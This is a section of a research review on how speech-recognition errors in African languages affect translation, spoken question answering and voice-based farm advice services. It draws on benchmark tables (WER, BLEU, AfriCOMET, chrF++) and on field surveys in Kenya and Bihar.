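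Adding synthetic speech helped less where real speech was scarce. With 34 real hours of Chichewa, 68 synthetic hours lowered the WER on FLEURS from 35.4% to 33.4%. With 19 real hours of Luo, synthetic speech did not improve the FLEURS score. The method requires a language model that can write in the target language. Reviewers rated the sentences in Kanuri and Kinande below four out of seven for readability, and some models wrote Hausa when asked for Kanuri.

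## Effects on translation, voice assistants and services

Most people who speak to a device want it to answer a question, translate something or make a payment, rather than produce a transcript. How much a transcription error matters to them depends on what the system does with the transcript.

### How errors pass along a chain

In a chain, or cascade, one program transcribes the speech and others translate the text or answer it. Most voice agents work this way, according to *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The alternative is a single model that takes in the audio and produces the translation or answer directly.

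*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five farm advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, each built as a chain of steps. In their example, a bean farmer in Kenya phones and asks in Swahili when to plant. The service transcribes the question, translates it into English, looks up the weather forecast and planting guides, and has a language model write an answer. It then translates the answer into Swahili and reads it aloud, five to eight seconds after the question.

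The chance that transcription, translation and answering all go right is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3$$

where $p_1$ is the chance that the transcript keeps the meaning, and $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the chances that translation and answering go right when everything before them did. If each is 90%, $P$ is 73%. The final answer may be right more often than that, because a language model can sometimes guess the intended word from context. It has little chance of doing so when the error leaves a sensible sentence.

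Suppose a health worker dictates "mpe vidonge vitatu kwa siku", Swahili for "give him three tablets a day", and the recogniser writes "vitano" (five) instead of "vitatu" (three). Two of the 23 letters are wrong, a CER of 9%, and one of the five words, a WER of 20%. The English translation, "give him five tablets a day", is fluent, but with 250-milligram tablets it raises the daily dose from 750 to 1,250 milligrams. If the recogniser had instead split "vidonge" into "vi donge", the WER would have been 40%, but the translator would probably still have given the right dose. The same confusion between three and five could change a payment from 3,000 ("elfu tatu") to 5,000 ("elfu tano").

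Farm services make errors of this kind, although the documented examples come from India. Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain*, studied recordings from FarmerChat, an advice app run by the non-profit Digital Green. The recogniser wrote the Hindi word for "claim" instead of "medicine" 335 times, and "stop" instead of "transplant" 88 times. Nothing in the live service checked the transcript, so the language model answered whatever question it received. Collis and colleagues report that one service in Bihar turned a Hindi speaker's "mushroom" into "mosquitoes" and searched for the wrong subject.

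A system that chains speech recognition and translation can also fail when the transcript is good. Partners in the same project collected 275 hours of Kikuyu speech from more than 500 farmers, checked 76 hours of it and fine-tuned MMS. This produced the best Kikuyu recogniser available at the time, but translations of its transcripts were much poorer. Collis and colleagues suspect the cause is the mark over ũ and ĩ, which some systems write as a tilde and others as a straight line. The translation models gave substantially different output depending on which mark was used.

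WER is therefore a rough guide to how well a service works. In *Talk2Agent*, Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the information needed for a computer task remained after transcription. Their measure's correlation with task completion was 0.246 higher than that of WER and CER. Singh and colleagues report that the Hindi recogniser with the lowest WER in an earlier test came fifth when errors on farming words counted for more. African benchmarks rarely isolate errors on important words like these, and Awobade and colleagues' AfriVox-v2 figures for sentences with numbers do not either.

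### Speech translation

In *Reassessing Speech Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Dauvet, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how much translation improves when the transcripts are better. Their system used Whisper-large-v3 to transcribe speech and NLLB, a Meta model, to translate the text. They fine-tuned Whisper on FLEURS and added a program that corrects its transcripts, but left NLLB unchanged. The table also gives results for two single models, SeamlessM4T fine-tuned on the five African languages and Gemini 2.0 Flash as released. BLEU, the translation score, runs from 0 to 100.

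| Language | WER, released chain | BLEU, released chain | WER, improved chain | BLEU, improved chain | BLEU, SeamlessM4T | BLEU, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 12.7 | 38.3 | – | – | – | 36.2 |
| Swahili | 42.9 | 25.0 | 22.9 | 28.4 | 31.2 | 31.9 |
| Hausa | 112.8 | 3.4 | 34.5 | 20.1 | 6.1 | 16.3 |
| Yoruba | 105.7 | 2.6 | 61.9 | 11.2 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Igbo | 106.6 | 1.8 | 50.9 | 13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 |
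| Ganda | 107.9 | 4.1 | 53.3 | 13.4 | 18.9 | 11.9 |

Because the translator stayed the same, the chain's gains must come from better transcripts. Fine-tuning Whisper on French, which it already transcribed well, had the opposite effect, raising WER to 24.7% and lowering BLEU to 31.5. The Swahili chain reached a BLEU of 28.4 with a similar WER. Most of French's 13-point lead over Swahili therefore disappears when the transcripts are about equally accurate, although transcripts with a WER of 23% may not lose the same amount of meaning in both languages.

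The better design varied by language. The improved chain scored highest in Hausa and Igbo, fine-tuned SeamlessM4T in Yoruba and Ganda, and Gemini in Swahili. The fine-tuned systems had trained on other FLEURS recordings, so part of their lead over Gemini may come from having trained on that kind of speech.

Spelling is one reason a single model could translate speech better than separate transcription and translation models. A translator working from an Igbo transcript without tone marks cannot tell "three pots" from "third pot", while a model that receives the audio still has the pitch. Even so, single models seem to benefit from writing a transcript. In the translation part of AfriVox, Awobade and colleagues got the best results by telling each model to transcribe the speech first and then translate it.

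Researchers scored the translations with BLEU and with AfriCOMET, a trained program that estimates how well a translation keeps the meaning. As a check, native speakers rated 50 translations in each of seven languages. Their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.70 with AfriCOMET scores and 0.52 with BLEU scores.

| Language | AfriCOMET, Gemini 2.0 Flash | AfriCOMET, GPT-4o | AfriCOMET, Whisper-large-v3 | BLEU, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
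|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 43.6 |
| Arabic | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 34.7 |
| Swahili | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 32.6 |
| Amharic | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 24.9 |
| Zulu | 0.71 | 0.40 | – | 22.9 |
| Hausa | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 21.1 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.54 | 0.29 | – | 10.9 |
| Yoruba | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 11.8 |
| Igbo | 0.37 | 0.29 | – | 5.8 |
| Fula | 0.35 | 0.30 | – | 2.4 |

Gemini's Swahili translations scored about as well as its French ones on AfriCOMET, though not on BLEU. Its Igbo and Fula translations kept little of the meaning. The recordings differ between languages, but the pattern also holds on the FLEURS portion, where the sentences are the same in every language. Gemini's BLEU score there was 33 for Arabic, 31 for Swahili, 18 for Hausa and 6 for Igbo. Later versions probably translate better, since Gemini 3 Flash makes far fewer transcription errors in Hausa,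 Igbo and Yoruba.

Fine-tuning helped a single model too. Awobade and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, on about 280 hours of speech in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Its AfriCOMET score rose from 0.18 to 0.54 in Igbo, from 0.19 to 0.39 in Hausa and from 0.20 to 0.29 in Yoruba. The training speech came from NaijaVoices, which is also one of the test collections.

### Answering spoken questions

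Poor answers to spoken questions may come from trouble processing speech or from weak knowledge of the language itself. *mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on the same kinds of task in speech and in writing, so the two causes can be compared. In one task, the model answered multiple-choice questions about a passage, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. In the other, it translated into English, and the translations were scored with chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation in short runs of letters and words.

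| Language family | Questions, written passage (% correct) | Questions, spoken passage (% correct) | Translation from text (chrF++) | Translation from speech (chrF++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | 87.8 | 78.4 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
| Afro-Asiatic | 84.6 | 66.9 | 62.7 | 49.4 |
| Atlantic-Congo | 73.4 | 52.4 | 51.0 | 33.2 |
| Nilotic | 58.0 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 22.6 |

Gemini was 26 points less accurate in Atlantic-Congo languages than in Indo-European ones when answering questions about spoken passages. The gap was still 14 points with written passages, so perfect transcription alone would not make the answers equally good.

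The contrast is sharper for Nilotic, which is represented only by Luo in this test. Fine-tuned encoders transcribe Luo with some of the lowest character error rates in FLEURS, yet Gemini's Luo scores were the lowest of any family on both written and spoken passages. Luo trailed Indo-European languages by 30 points on written passages and 38 points on spoken ones. The Afro-Asiatic average is less informative about sub-Saharan Africa because it includes Arabic, Hebrew and Maltese.

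Gemini correctly answered 55.5% of questions about spoken passages in African languages and 81.7% in the languages of western, northern and southern Europe. GPT-4o answered 45.6% and 74.3% correctly.

Other studies support the link between transcription and understanding. *Speech-MASSIVE* (2024) reports that a chain lost more accuracy in identifying a speaker's request in languages with a higher WER, such as Hungarian and Vietnamese. *Fleurs-SLU* (Schmidt, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between transcription quality and understanding across up to 102 languages. It also found that chains were more robust than classifiers built directly on speech encoders, but that commercial speech language models matched or beat the chains.

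*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that people might actually ask. Native speakers of 15 African languages wrote and recorded about 500 questions per language about pictures of local life, and also wrote them in English. Open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters answered only 2–5% correctly when the questions were spoken in an African language and had no answer options. Most of these models also got 85% or more of the words wrong in transcription.

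Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well with speech as with text. On written multiple-choice questions, it scored 79% in English and 76% in the African languages. Without answer options, it got only 38% right even in written English, so it was limited more by its knowledge of the subject than by speech recognition. Its size and training data are not public, so comparing it with small open models cannot separate the effect of language coverage from that of model size.

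### Assistants and services in use

Imam and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant recognised no African languages, apparently not counting Arabic, though the companies may have added some since. Chatbots built on speech language models, such as Gemini, respond in several African languages. But Beyene and colleagues note that developers rarely disclose which languages they trained on, so users may have to test whether a chatbot works in theirs.

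*τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest tests of voice agents, used 4,500 simulated calls in English and five other languages, none of them African. Task completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi was within 3.2 points of English, but it was 14.7 points lower in Korean and 8.4 points lower in Mandarin. Task completion can therefore be much lower than in English even for languages with plenty of training data.

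The best evidence from use comes from a survey of more than 800 farmers about the farm services in Kenya and Bihar, carried out by the research company 60 Decibels. The services' average net promoter score, the share of users who would strongly recommend a service minus the share who would not, was 60. Digital farm services usually score 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. Women gave higher scores than men. A third of the farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so.

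These results probably overstate how good the services are. About 30% of the respondents had a university, polytechnic or similar qualification, a far higher share than among smallholders in general. The services worked well in English, Swahili and Hindi but not in Kikuyu or Bhojpuri, so people who speak only those languages are unlikely to be among the satisfied users. Collis and colleagues do not break the scores down by language. The scores also measure satisfaction, not harvests, and the project's partners are still preparing trials that measure yields and income.

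Singh and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of errors. They had a language model compare one recogniser's transcripts of farmers' questions in Hindi, Telugu and Odia with human transcripts. The model classified the point of the question as lost in 6% of the quietest recordings and 10% of the noisiest. The share may well be higher in African languages with higher error rates, but there seems to be no equivalent measurement for them.

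The evidence is even thinner for health and public services. Awobade and colleagues write that African deployments in health, farming and finance already use text in widely spoken languages. Their medical test uses written doctor–patient conversations that paid native speakers translated and read aloud, not recordings of real consultations. No published field study appears to compare outcomes, such as correct doses or completed payments, between speakers of well-supported and poorly supported languages. The warnings about wrong treatments and payments are therefore plausible but not based on measured harm.

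The people most exposed to errors are the least able to notice them. Someone who can read can check a transcript if the service shows one on screen, but a caller on a basic phone hears only the final answer. Collis and colleagues found phone lines indispensable for reaching women farmers and older people, who often have less access to smartphones. People who speak no supported language have to use another language, ask someone to speak for them or go without the service. Helpers create another problem because their voices end up in the recording. About a fifth of the manually checked FarmerChat recordings had more than one speaker. Processing that included isolating the farmer's voice cut the WER on such recordings by 32–42% with three commercial recognisers.

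Speakers of languages without a standard written form cannot use an ordinary chain, because there is no agreed way to write the transcript. Schmidt and colleagues argue that these languages need models that understand speech directly. A chain could instead translate the speech straight into English text, but that requires recordings paired with translations, which few small languages have.
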